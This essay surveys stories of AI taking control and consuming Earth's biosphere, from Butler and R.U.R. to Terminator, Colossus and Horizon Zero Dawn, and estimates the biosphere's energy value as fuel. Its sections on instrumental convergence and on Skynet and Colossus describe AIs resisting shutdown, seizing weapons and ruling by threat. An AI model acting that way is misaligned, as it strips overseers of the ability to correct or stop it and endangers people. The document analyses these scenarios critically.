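# AI that consumes all life on Earth: the stories, the physics and the effect on how people see AI risk

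## The scenario and where it comes from

In some stories about artificial intelligence (AI), machines take control of the Earth and use up or kill everything that lives there. Novelists, film-makers and game designers have used the idea, and commentators sometimes offer it as a forecast. Writers have imagined machines supplanting people since at least the 1860s, though in early versions the machines mostly left plants and animals alone.

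The scenario has three steps. Machines gain control, so that people can no longer direct or stop them. The machines then consume or kill living things across the whole biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth and the places they live in. This leaves a dead planet where nothing grows back. Each step has its own difficulties, so a story can be plausible at one step and implausible at the next. Machines might gain control by outsmarting people, but consuming the biosphere would also take energy and a great deal of machinery. To leave the Earth barren, they would also have to be thorough, because even a few surviving seeds or microbes could grow and spread again.

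Stories differ most at the middle step. In some, living things are fuel. A runaway swarm of military robots feeds on them in the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn*, and the machines of *The Matrix* draw power from captive people. In others, living things are raw material. Grey goo, an imagined mass of tiny machines, turns the biosphere into copies of itself, and the paperclip maximizer, an AI imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes all available matter into paperclips because it has no other goal. Life may also die as a by-product of industry. This is roughly what happens in one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, where factories spread until people are in the way. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared this kind of harm to that done by someone in charge of a hydroelectric scheme who floods an anthill but has no grudge against the ants.

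Other stories make killing the machine's purpose. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), three military supercomputers merge into one, called AM, which kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Hatred of people is the most familiar motive, but it is the least useful for explaining the death of all life on Earth, because a machine that hates people has no obvious reason to kill plants and other animals.

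### Three different outcomes

Discussions of AI catastrophe often confuse three outcomes. In the first, people lose control and machines make the decisions that matter, but people survive, perhaps in comfort. In the second, people die out but forests and insects survive. In the third, all life dies out.

The end of all life would include human extinction, but human extinction would leave most other species alive. People could lose control of AI without anyone dying. They could also go extinct without AI taking control, if they used it as a weapon in a war that nobody survived. So even if AI could seize power, it would take a further argument to show that it would kill everyone, and another to explain how it would sterilise an ocean.

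Fiction has clear examples of the milder outcomes. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm. They do this so zealously that they forbid any activity with the slightest risk, and they use medicine to make people content with having nothing to do. In the Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974), robots on another planet decide to improve its inhabitants by removing any traits that seem to prevent happiness. One of these is the drive to reproduce, so the population dies out without a war.

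### The researchers' vocabulary

Researchers who study AI risk have their own terms for parts of this story. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world's decisions and resources, and people cannot take it back. Loss of control is a broader term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This could include a runaway system that does great damage without governing anything.

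Most takeover arguments assume a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They also assume that it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. To explain why it would seek power, they also rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals.

An AI whose only goal is to win at chess would have a reason to gather resources, because more computing power would help it win and money would buy more computing power. It would also have a reason to prevent a shutdown, because it can't win any more games once it is switched off. Both reasons follow from the goal, even though nobody designed the AI to seek resources or avoid shutdown. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to make paperclips or cure a disease. It extends to living things because they are made of matter and occupy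 land that the AI could use.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that natural selection gave humans their drives to dominate and acquire, and that an AI with a different origin need not share them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun adds that engineers have no reason to build a drive for self-preservation into a robot. Both points are strong objections to films in which a computer becomes conscious and resentful. They are weaker objections to instrumental convergence, because a machine could seek extra resources without an inherited or deliberately designed drive to do so, if it pursued a goal hard enough for those resources to be worth having. The two sides disagree mainly about whether real systems would pursue any goal that hard.

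An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A permanent loss of control may also qualify. Because the definition concerns only humanity, it does not distinguish human extinction from the extinction of all life on Earth. A threat model is a description of the chain of causes that could lead to a harm, including who or what acts at each step. To turn a film synopsis into a threat model, someone would have to specify which machines are involved, what they are pursuing, what powers them and whom they have to get past.

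### Butler and the machines that need us

The fear that something will replace humans is older than the fear of machines. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to build a mate for his creature because he fears their descendants would threaten the human species. Darwin's theory of evolution later led writers to imagine that machines might have descendants too.

Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate who had gone to New Zealand to farm sheep, got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 he published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, under the name Cellarius. Butler compared the rapid development of machinery, from the lever to the steamships of his day, with the slow progress of animals and plants. He argued that people were breeding their own successors by giving machines more power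 to regulate themselves every year, and that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, as a sensible farmer treats his stock, because they would depend on people to build, feed and repair them. "They cannot kill us and eat us as we do sheep", he wrote. He thought machines would be at least as badly off without mankind as people would be without animals.

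Butler's reassurance holds, as he said himself, only until machines can reproduce on their own. He thought that day was remote, but pointed out that machinery already helped to make machinery. The letter offers people no protection once machines can do so alone, which may be why it ends by demanding that every machine be destroyed, even though it promises people a comfortable domestication. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant any of this. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve, reports that commentators disagree even on whether Butler was supporting Darwin or criticising him. Two years after the letter, Butler was describing machines as extra limbs of the human body.

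Butler returned to the darker version in 1872 in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about an imaginary country. Three of its chapters make up the "Book of the Machines", and he later recalled that the newspaper letter was the first part of the novel he had written. The new chapters weaken the condition that had kept people safe, because Butler now argued that no single machine needs to produce a complete copy of itself. A whole community can share the work of reproduction, as when bees pollinate flowers or an ant colony leaves breeding to a few of its members. He observed that few machines of his day had been made without the help of other machines. He also feared that machines would live as parasites on people's love of material comfort, while human bodies wasted away from disuse. The citizens of Erewhon respond by banning machinery.

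In a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), George Eliot's narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They take over unskilled work, then skilled work, and humanity degenerates and goes extinct. The planet fills with beings "blind and deaf as the inmost rock", which carry on intricate activities with no consciousness anywhere. Samuel Butler believed that Eliot had copied his *Erewhon*, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* finds it quite possible that she reached the idea independently.

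Of these Victorian texts, Eliot's comes closest to describing a dead Earth. She imagines a planet without consciousness, which, read literally, would have no animals either. But her machines do not consume living things. People gradually die out because they are no longer needed, and the narrator regrets the loss of minds but hardly considers plants.

### The robots of *R.U.R.*

The first famous story of robots massacring humans is a play that Karel Čapek wrote in Prague in 1920. Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair produced the English version, Čapek (1923), *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are artificial flesh, not metal, and a factory on a remote island makes them by the hundred thousand as cheap workers without feelings. A visitor named Helena wants them to be more human, and to please her one of the company's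 scientists secretly alters the formula for a few hundred of them. The leaders of a revolt come from this group, and the revolt succeeds easily because robots far outnumber people and governments have long used them as soldiers.

A year later the only human left alive is Alquist, a builder whom the robots spared because he works with his hands. He does not know how to make more robots. The formula has burnt, the scientists who understood it are dead, and the machines in the factory produce only shapeless lumps. Eight million robots have died in the past year, and within twenty years none will remain. Butler had predicted that machines would fare badly without mankind, and these robots do because they rebelled while they still needed humans to make more of them.

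The robots tell Alquist that in one year they have mined a billion tons of coal and run nine million spindles day and night, and that they have no room left for what they have made. It was all for future generations, which will not come. This is an early picture of industry that keeps running after its customers are dead. Čapek killed off all of humanity except one old man, but he left nature in fairly good health, unlike the modern scenario, in which the planet dies too. A robot, also named Helena, has found an abandoned cottage overgrown with weeds, along with two dogs that licked her hands and their puppies.

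The ending is more hopeful in some versions than in others. In the English text of 1923, two robots fall in love and Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve. According to a guide to the play at Seton Hill University, Selver toned the ending down considerably, and a translation from the 1990s gave English readers a chilling final speech by a robot called Damon.

Some thirty years after Čapek, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He observed that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. In this passage Turing predicted that people would lose control, but he did not describe machines killing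 them en masse or ruining the planet.

### How common the dead Earth is

AI has since become common in films and television. Stat Significant's newsletter analysis *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* uses a statistical model to estimate that AI features in nearly 15 per cent of mainstream films this decade, after one rise in the 1980s and another that began in the 2010s. Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, reports that a search for "artificial intelligence" on the film site IMDb returned 735 titles in 2020. Her title names three roles that AI plays in films, only one of which is a threat. Sci-fi Interfaces' *What AI Stories Aren’t We Telling (That We Should Be)?* (2018) collects the lessons that films and television series offer about AI.

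A count of takeover stories by how much life they leave alive is harder to find, so the claim that stories of a consumed Earth are a minority is a judgement based on the best-known titles, though not a difficult one. The machines in these films threaten people but don't set out to consume the rest of life on Earth. In *The Terminator* they wage war on people. The defence computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) rules people and offers them a choice between peace under its government and death. HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of a spaceship's crew.

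Bostrom has described a "good story bias" in fiction, which favors scenarios that make a good plot. A war with robots gives a screenwriter much more to film than an Earth on which everything has died, because it has heroes, setbacks and perhaps a victory at the end. Among the modern examples above, the only ones that end with a dead planet are the backstory of a video game and two thought experiments.

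## How the machines gain control in fiction

To consume the Earth, a machine would first have to overcome the people living there. Writers have given their machines very different reasons for trying, and the reason often determines how much life survives.

### Self-defence

The best-known machine takeover is explained in a few lines of dialogue in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). A soldier from the future says that the military trusted a defence computer called Skynet to run everything. It became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, even those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet takes charge of America's strategic defences, learns very fast and becomes self-aware, and its frightened operators try to switch it off. It responds by firing American missiles at Russia, because it knows that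 the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

Skynet already controls the weapons because the military has taken people out of the decision to launch, so the operators can only try to switch off its power. After the war, Skynet's automated factories build patrol machines and the human-looking Terminators that hunt survivors. Neither film explains how the factories keep running. A nuclear war would wreck many of the power stations, mines and railways that factories depend on, and Skynet has killed a large share of the people who could repair them. Čapek's robots make a similar mistake when they kill the scientists who know how to produce more robots.

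It is also unclear why a computer that becomes self-aware would want to kill anyone. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer on the Moon becomes self-aware after its owners give it enough extra hardware and tasks, and it becomes the hero's best friend. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that a machine with general intelligence will be capable of self-awareness only because it can be aware of every kind of thing, itself included, so on his view a machine's becoming self-aware explains very little about why it would kill.

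The operators' attempt to shut Skynet down in *Terminator 2* better explains why it attacks. A defence computer would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it had no feelings about its operators, as would an AI whose only goal is to win at chess. The plot is therefore more plausible than its reputation suggests. But stopping a few operators doesn't require a nuclear war. Skynet also has to conclude that anyone left alive might try again, and the films do little to justify that conclusion.

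### An order carried out too literally

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film based on a novel by D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer irrevocable control of the country's nuclear missiles to prevent war. The computer's designer, Charles Forbin, seals it beneath the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor.

Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree, then cut the link when the machines begin communicating in a language that nobody can follow. Each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and the leaders reconnect them. From then on Colossus rules by threat. It puts Forbin under constant surveillance, has his Soviet colleague killed, and orders both governments to aim their missiles at countries it doesn't yet control. The scientists try to overload the computer while the two governments secretly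 replace the missiles' triggers with fakes. Colossus notices both plots, has the programmers responsible for the overload executed, and detonates two missiles, killing thousands of people.

In its broadcast to the world, Colossus promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, and says it had to kill thousands "to prevent the death of millions later on" (reproduced in TCM's *The Forbin Project*). Critics disagree about whether the computer is still following orders when it takes over. A writer for the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons sees the takeover as a consequence of the original task, since a computer can't guarantee peace unless it controls the species that starts wars. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the computer as developing "ambitions of its own".

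The dialogue favours the first reading. In a line quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*, the machine says, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war", and adds that it has done so. Its plan to remove Crete's 500,000 inhabitants and build a much larger computer there looks more like ambition. But a machine ordered to keep the peace for ever would also have a use for more computing power, so the plan fits either reading.

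The film gives a weak explanation of why anyone would build a computer like this. *Colossus*, an online essay about the film, objects that viewers have to accept that both sides in the Cold War would give machines irrevocable control, and that the American president would be strangely complacent. Jones's novel offers a partial answer. The government in the novel thinks an unemotional computer beyond anyone's reach will make the country and the world safer, but a defence strong enough to keep out Soviet saboteurs also keeps out Forbin.

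Fictional machines ordered to prevent war can treat people very differently. In the film *Singularity* (2017), a supercomputer with instructions similar to Colossus's reasons that humans cause wars and decides to kill them all. Colossus prefers to govern them. Neither machine has any reason to attack other species, because only humans start wars. In the last of Jones's three Colossus novels, the danger to the planet comes from Martians, who want half of the Earth's oxygen.

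### A weapon that outlives its makers

In Fred Saberhagen's *Without a Thought* (1963), a machine called a berserker does not have to seize control because it has been at war from the start. It is a spacegoing fortress nearly as wide as New Jersey, with nothing alive on board. Its makers died long ago, but it still follows their command to destroy anything that lives. In two days it can pound the surface of a planet into a cloud of dust and steam a hundred miles deep. People in the story believe that random radioactive decay inside the machine chooses its tactics, which would make them impossible to predict.

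In later stories the berserkers also have bases that manufacture more of them, and human collaborators who help them in exchange for living a little longer. In *Berserker* (Saberhagen, 1967), both sides in the original war die out. Saberhagen left it unclear whether the side that built the weapons forgot to exempt itself or a malfunction removed the exemption.

People do better than the builders, though only by a trick. In the 1963 story, a pilot named Del Murray has to hold off a berserker until another ship arrives. The berserker has a beam that stops its victims from planning, and it proposes a simplified game of checkers over the radio, apparently to test whether the beam is working. Murray leaves the game to his alien pet, which plays using a simple learning machine he has built from a couple of hundred small boxes of coloured beads. Each box shows a board position, and each bead stands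 for a move. When the pet loses a game, it throws away the beads it used. Murray survives because this gradually removes the bad moves, until the boxes play perfectly.

It is doubtful that Saberhagen's berserkers hate anything, although the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berserkers* describes them as "implacably life-hating". His first story calls the berserker's war on life "unconscious". In a later story, published by Baen, a captured berserker lying in pieces on a laboratory bench still repeats its basic programmed command, "Life is to be destroyed". However, the publicity for the 1967 book describes the machines' computers as self-aware and more intelligent than any human. The plots work either way, since a berserker with no feelings would sterilise a planet just as thoroughly.

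Berserkers come much closer to the image of a barren Earth than Skynet or Colossus does, but they don't consume what they kill, and people didn't build them. The same is true of some similar machines in other stories. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the idea back to a 1948 story by Theodore Sturgeon, in which a relic of an old interstellar war is programmed to wipe out organic life, and forward to Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987), in which deceptive machines destroy the Earth. Astronomers also use Saberhagen's name for his machines. One possible explanation for why nobody has found signs of intelligent aliens is the "berserker hypothesis" that something has been killing them.

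### Killing people to protect the rest of life

In Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), an AI called Archos decides that it must exterminate humanity to prevent the destruction of life on Earth. If Archos succeeded completely, the planet might well have more wildlife than before, unlike the barren Earth of stories in which AI consumes all life.

Archos, which has no nuclear arsenal, spreads a computer virus through the world's automated technology and waits. At "Zero Hour", a year after its activation, all the infected machines attack at once and civilisation collapses almost immediately. People can't respond in time because the attackers are already among them, as cars in the street and robots in the home. The survivors eventually defeat Archos with the help of robots that have broken free of its control.

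The plot requires the virus to run on machines of many different makes and stay hidden for months while engineers service and update them. Even if human activity is destroying other species, killing everyone isn't necessarily the best remedy for an AI that can control the world's machinery, since it could presumably shut down the most harmful industries first. A sudden collapse would also leave dams, refineries and nuclear plants untended unless Archos took over their upkeep. In the television series *The 100*, which began in 2014, an AI has an even cruder plan, which is to save the Earth from overpopulation by starting a nuclear war.

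Archos is unusual because it has to acquire its power. The American military gives Skynet control of its missiles, two governments do the same with their defence computers, and the berserkers' builders arm them for a war. In these stories, people or aliens have already given away most of their control by the time it becomes a concern. The stories are therefore decent warnings about automating weapons, but they say little about how an AI without an arsenal could get one. The non-fiction book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, covers that stage at much greater length.

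### Why the war lasts so long

In James Cameron's Terminator films, Skynet kills three billion people in a surprise attack but, oddly, loses the war. By 2029 the survivors have beaten it so badly that it resorts to sending an assassin back in time. The story would not work with a more competent Skynet, because the audience needs to see what to fear and the heroes need enough time and luck to fight back.

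The Polish literary scholar Antoni Smuszkiewicz compared stories of robot revolt to horror fiction, in which something disrupts a stable world and destroys the characters' confidence in it. This kind of horror works best when the threat has a body, because a metal skeleton with red eyes is easier to film than a computer virus and actors can physically fight it.

The need for a hopeful ending has the same effect. In *Transcendence* (2014) a scientist's uploaded mind copies itself across the internet, makes money on the stock market and pursues breakthroughs in nanotechnology. It is far more capable than most film villains, but its opponents still defeat it with a virus derived from its own source code. A reviewer for Vice complained that such an intelligence would have rewritten that code long before. Even the animated film *9* (2009), set after a machine has wiped out humanity, ends with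 a few surviving rag dolls bringing organic life back to Earth. *Colossus* is an exception. The computer is still in charge when the film ends and, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, is likely to remain so.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), argued that the good-story bias could also distort people's judgement about the future. If films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, then scenarios that make good stories will feel more familiar, and we will overestimate their probability. He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. Such an ending "wouldn't be much fun to watch", but it may be much more probable than one in which heroes beat an army of robots.

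Bostrom proposed lowering our confidence in dramatic scenarios and raising it in dull ones. He thought this would shift probability towards the risks that make the worst stories, and might raise our estimate of the total risk of existential catastrophe. The first effect follows from his premise, but the second is less certain. A century without catastrophe also makes a dull story, so the same correction should make that outcome look more likely too. Bostrom offered no measurements of the bias, and he admitted that research on how people misjudge risk was ambiguous. His argument is a reason to doubt robot-war scenarios in particular, but it can't show how dangerous AI is.

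### Malice and indifference

Some scholars think that, unlike in the films, a real takeover would succeed or fail quickly, and any harm to people would be a side effect of the machine pursuing some other goal. They argue that a long war needs two sides of roughly equal strength. An AI much weaker than its opponents would lose early, and one much stronger would have no reason to start fighting before it was sure to win. It also wouldn't send humanoid soldiers from house to house if it had a faster weapon, such as a disease. This argument depends on a large gap in ability. If several AI systems of middling ability were competing, or if people gave up control a little at a time, a takeover could take years.

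People who argue that AI could be dangerous without malice usually put it in the terms of Stephen Hawking, who wrote in 2015 that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals didn't match their own. His example was an engineer who floods an anthill for a hydroelectric project without bearing the ants any ill will.

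Hawking's point is a fair criticism of AM, Harlan Ellison's vengeful supercomputer, but it applies less well to other stories. Colossus has nothing against people, the first berserker is barely conscious, Skynet acts out of fear, and Archos acts out of concern for other species. Unlike Hawking's engineer, who hardly thinks about the ants, these four machines attack people deliberately.

Stephen Hawking compared people in the way of an indifferent AI to ants in a valley about to be flooded for a dam. Unlike the ants, people might be able to stop the project by switching off the AI, so it could not ignore them as easily, even if it cared nothing for their welfare. It might resist being shut down, as Skynet does in *Terminator 2*, but without the anger. The comparison also has a limit when the subject is the end of all life, because a reservoir drowns only the ants in its valley. An indifferent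 AI would kill everything on Earth only if its projects covered the whole planet or poisoned whatever they didn't cover.

Other scholars are more positive about fiction. The philosopher Huw Price has argued that the kind of imagination that goes into science fiction "is likely to be extremely important" for understanding the range of futures humanity could face. Bostrom was worried about how probable people think each future is, while Price was interested in whether they think of it at all, so their views are compatible. For example, *Colossus* might introduce a viewer to the idea of a machine that takes an order too literally, but also lead them to overestimate the chance of a computer that makes speeches on television.

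Price's defence would be stronger if the stories were more varied. Another story about a robot war adds little variety. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" adds more, because its robots take over without a war, by looking after people too well.

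## Living things as fuel

A machine that controls the planet still needs a reason to consume the life on it, and the simplest reason is energy. Plants and animals contain chemical energy, and a robot that could burn them would never have to return to a base for fuel.

The backstory of *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a video game by the Dutch studio Guerrilla Games, uses this idea. The game is the closest match to the full scenario among well-known stories, because its machines escape control and eat every living thing.

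### The Faro Plague

The player controls Aloy, a young hunter in the thirty-first century. Small tribes live in the ruins of the western United States among machines that look and behave like large animals, and nobody remembers where the machines came from. Aloy pieces together their origin from old recordings.

Bosman and van Wieringen (2023) recount the history in *Horizon Zero Dawn and Horizon Forbidden West*. The company Faro Automated Solutions becomes known for robots that clean up the environment, and by the end of the 2040s it has moved into weapons. Its Chariot robots fight as a collective. They can use biomass, meaning living matter, as backup fuel and process it to make more of themselves.

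According to the fan-written Horizon Wiki, the largest Chariots can crawl over mountains and do most of the manufacturing, while smaller ones fight and bring them biomass. Any Chariot can take over an enemy's automated weapons. Ted Faro, the company's owner, insisted on software with no back door, and a supercomputer would need fifty years to break its encryption. This prevents enemies from hacking the Chariots but leaves his customers unable to override them if they go wrong.

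Late in 2064 one swarm stops obeying orders, probably because of a software glitch. Its designers meant biomass to be an emergency fuel for when an enemy cut the supply lines, but the robots keep multiplying and need more and more fuel, so biomass becomes their normal source. Elisabet Sobeck, a roboticist who used to work for Faro, calculates that they will consume all organic matter on Earth within fifteen months. Bosman and van Wieringen say the destruction actually took fifteen months. On the wiki that figure is only Sobeck's projection, and a desperate military campaign then slows the swarm.

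That campaign depends on military leaders falsely telling the public that Sobeck is building a superweapon. Millions of civilians fight to give her time to finish it. Sobeck has concluded that nobody can stop the swarm, and she is actually building GAIA, an AI meant to restore life after everything has died. GAIA takes up to a century to crack the robots' deactivation codes. It then cleans the air and water and, according to PlayStation's plot summary of *Horizon Zero Dawn*, raises new people and animals from frozen embryos. The new people start again in tribes because Faro has destroyed the archive that would have educated them.

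One of GAIA's component programs, HADES, is designed to destroy the biosphere if a restoration goes badly, so that GAIA can try again. About twenty years before the main events of the game, a signal of unknown origin makes HADES independent of GAIA. HADES then tries to reactivate the buried Faro robots to destroy the new biosphere, but Aloy stops it.

*Horizon Zero Dawn* gives a better account of how machines might consume the Earth than most films do, because its robots need no hatred and hardly any ambition. They refuel and multiply, as their makers designed them to, and nobody can tell them to stop. The extinction is so complete mainly for the sake of the story. John Gonzalez, the game's narrative director, explained in GamesRadar+'s *In this time of new beginnings* that a war between nations and robots seemed too familiar and wouldn't explain how people had forgotten all their technology.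 He wanted a catastrophe that reduced the Earth to "a barren rock". Stories usually need survivors, so Gonzalez set the extinction a thousand years in the past and made it reversible.

Gonzalez also said that he had drawn on real technology. He told GamesRadar+ that military planners want robots that can decide to kill, can repair and copy themselves, and can run on biomass. The American military had indeed paid for work on a robot that would run on biomass.

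### The robot that was going to eat twigs

Robotic Technology Inc., a small American company, came up with the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) in 2003 and later won funding for it from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company's project overview, *EATR*, describes a vehicle such as a robotic Humvee with sensors that could tell wood and grass from rocks and metal. A robotic arm would cut up plants with a tool such as a circular saw and put the pieces into a combustion chamber. The heat would drive an engine, which would charge a battery. The overview also describes the robot coming across a dumpster by chance and learning that dumpsters are good places to find paper and cardboard.

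The company wanted a vehicle that could spend long periods on reconnaissance, for example in the mountains of Afghanistan, without anyone bringing it fuel. It argued that solar power alone would be too weak for most ground vehicles. Biomass makes most sense for missions like these, because a kilogram of dry wood contains roughly twenty times as much energy as a charged lithium-ion battery of the same weight, and a vehicle in a forest can collect more as it travels.

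On 7 July 2009 Cyclone Power Technologies, the Florida firm building the engine, announced that it had finished the first stage of the work. *Company Says No 'Flesh-Eating' Ground Drones* (2009) quoted two of the headlines that soon followed, "Dawn of the corpse-eating robots?" and "Pentagon contracts company for flesh-eating robots". The two companies replied in a statement, reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Cyclone Power Technologies Responds to Rumors about "Flesh Eating" Military Robot* (2009), that the robot was "strictly vegetarian". They said that the engine ran on twigs, grass clippings and wood chips, and that desecrating the dead was a war crime. Harry Schoell, Cyclone's chief executive, said he understood the public's concern about robots feeding on people, "but that is not our mission".

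No evidence has emerged that anyone planned to run EATR on corpses, but the reporters had some basis for the idea. The project overview said that the robot could use "other organically-based energy sources" as well as biomass. Popular Science's *Cyclone Biomass Engine Takes Next Step in Powering DARPA's EATR Bot* (2009) reported that, according to the defence analyst Peter Singer, a scientist had once included "dead bodies" in a list of possible biomass fuels. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* noted that the developers had yet to work out how the robot would distinguish plants from animals, so its vegetarian diet was still only a plan.

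Robotic Technology's president, Robert Finkelstein, told Biodiesel Magazine that 150 pounds (68 kg) of vegetation could take the robot 100 miles. He expected it to need between 3 and 12 pounds of dry vegetation for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Dry plant matter contains about 18 megajoules per kilogram, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so the system would have turned between 4 and 15 per cent of the vegetation's energy into electricity.

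Cyclone delivered an engine to the University of Maryland in early 2010. The company's announcement, reprinted in Engadget's *EATR's engine officially complete, and this robot's one step closer to reality* (2010), said the engine could supply up to 10 kilowatts of electricity. In the planned demonstration, it would power only the sensors, computers and arm, and would not drive the vehicle. Finkelstein had hoped to have a prototype vehicle by April 2011 and an operational system a year or two later. Gizmodo's *Remember EATR, the Military Robot That Was Supposed to Eat Humans?* later reported that, as far as it knew, the developers had dropped the plans. But Robotic Technology Inc.'s web page, *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project*, which carries a 2025 copyright notice, still describes the project as "advancing", though it mentions no finished vehicle.

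### Eight flies and two metres

Researchers in Bristol got a robot to run on animals, though very slowly. They began in 2000 with a machine that hunted slugs. Its arm could find and catch them, but digesting them would never have produced enough energy to catch more, according to *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* in The Engineer.

Their next approach used microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and an electrode collects some of the electrons released. *Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, describes a robot called EcoBot II, which weighed 780 grams and ran on bacteria from sewage sludge. The researchers gave each of its eight fuel cells one fly. The robot built up charge for about fourteen minutes, moved two or three centimetres towards a light, sent a temperature reading by radio and stopped to charge again. At that rate it took six hours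 to travel half a metre. Left running until it stopped for good, it lasted eleven days on average and covered two metres.

EcoBot II couldn't find or catch food, and somebody had to moisten its electrodes by hand during the first days of the long runs. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a more independent successor, designed to collect food and water, digest the food and get rid of the waste. The robot ran on sludge for seven days before a mechanical failure forced a person to intervene.

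The Bristol group then became more interested in human waste than in prey. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reported that the scientists had moved on to generating energy from urine. A machine that runs on wastewater does not need to catch living things. A later interview on Robohub discussed connecting a robot vacuum cleaner's charging station to a toilet or kitchen sink. *Microbial fuel cells powering* (Ieropoulos and Zertuche Moreno, 2025) reviews the technology's practical uses and the lessons from field trials.

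### What the biosphere is worth as fuel

A few flies or a load of branches can keep one machine going. The Faro swarm is a different proposition, because it has to get its energy from the whole biosphere. The biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that all living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Carbon makes up roughly half of dry biomass, so the total dry mass is about 1,100 billion tonnes, or 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms. At 18 megajoules per kilogram, its energy content is:

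1.1 × 10^15 kg × 1.8 × 10^7 J/kg ≈ 2 × 10^22 J

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), so burning every living thing on Earth with perfect efficiency could supply the world for about thirty years. But the Earth absorbs sunlight at a rate of about 122,000 terawatts, so it takes in the same 2 × 10^22 joules in about two days.

If the swarm burned the whole biosphere in fifteen months, it would release heat at an average rate of about 500 terawatts, twenty-five times the rate at which people use energy now. The fire would not run out of oxygen, since it would consume only about a thousandth of what is in the atmosphere. Engines like EATR's would convert that heat into between about 20 and 75 terawatts of electricity, and less if the robots kept some of the biomass to build copies of themselves.

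Solar panels in a sunny place produce about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Two million square kilometres of them, roughly the area of Mexico, would match the top of that range and would still produce power in the sixteenth month, after the living fuel had run out. More efficient engines would narrow the gap in power, but even perfect ones would run out of fuel on the same date. Nuclear fuel also compares well with living things, since splitting all the atoms in one kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much energy as burning more than 4,000 tonnes of dry wood.

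The biosphere would also get harder for the swarm to eat as it ran out. Plants hold about four fifths of the biosphere's carbon, nearly all of it on land, where a robot with a saw could reach most of it. But roughly an eighth of the total lies deep underground, mostly in microbes scattered through rock and sediment. Life in the sea contains only about 6 billion tonnes of carbon, spread through 1.3 billion cubic kilometres of water. That carbon holds roughly 160 joules of energy per cubic metre of water, enough to lift the water less than two centimetres.

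Some parts of the sea are much richer than this average. Ieropoulos and colleagues suggested that a robot could explore underwater while feeding on plankton, and a small, slow instrument in fertile water might manage it. A machine that filtered the deep ocean for food, or drilled through kilometres of rock for microbes, would almost certainly use more energy than it gained. A swarm that lived only on biomass would therefore run out of energy before it had sterilised the planet. It would need another energy source to continue, and with that source it would no longer need biomass as fuel.

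Much of the Faro Plague remains plausible, but the game's claim that everything dies is weak. A swarm that stripped the land of plants would starve most land animals and nearly all people, even if it never touched a microbe. Biomass is a poor choice of fuel, but that wouldn't matter, because a malfunctioning robot that refuels from the nearest tree doesn't compare alternatives.

Stories in which a highly capable AI consumes the biosphere for power are much harder to reconcile with the arithmetic. An AI that could outwit humanity could presumably work out that sunlight and uranium are better energy sources. It might still destroy forests to make room for solar panels, but not to burn the wood for power.

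### People as batteries

*The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, has the best-known machines that feed on living things. Their fuel is people, who are an even worse source of energy. The machines keep most of humanity asleep in pods, connected to a simulation of ordinary life, and draw energy from their bodies. Morpheus, a rebel leader, explains that the machines ran on sunlight until people darkened the sky to cut them off, and then turned to humans for energy.

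"The Second Renaissance", a two-part animated film from 2003, tells the history behind The Matrix. A robot servant kills its owner to avoid being scrapped, and people respond by destroying robots in large numbers. The surviving machines found their own country, Zero One, and its industries outcompete everyone else's. Human governments blockade it and later attack it with nuclear weapons. When the humans start to lose the war, they darken the sky, but the machines still win and use the defeated population as a power supply.

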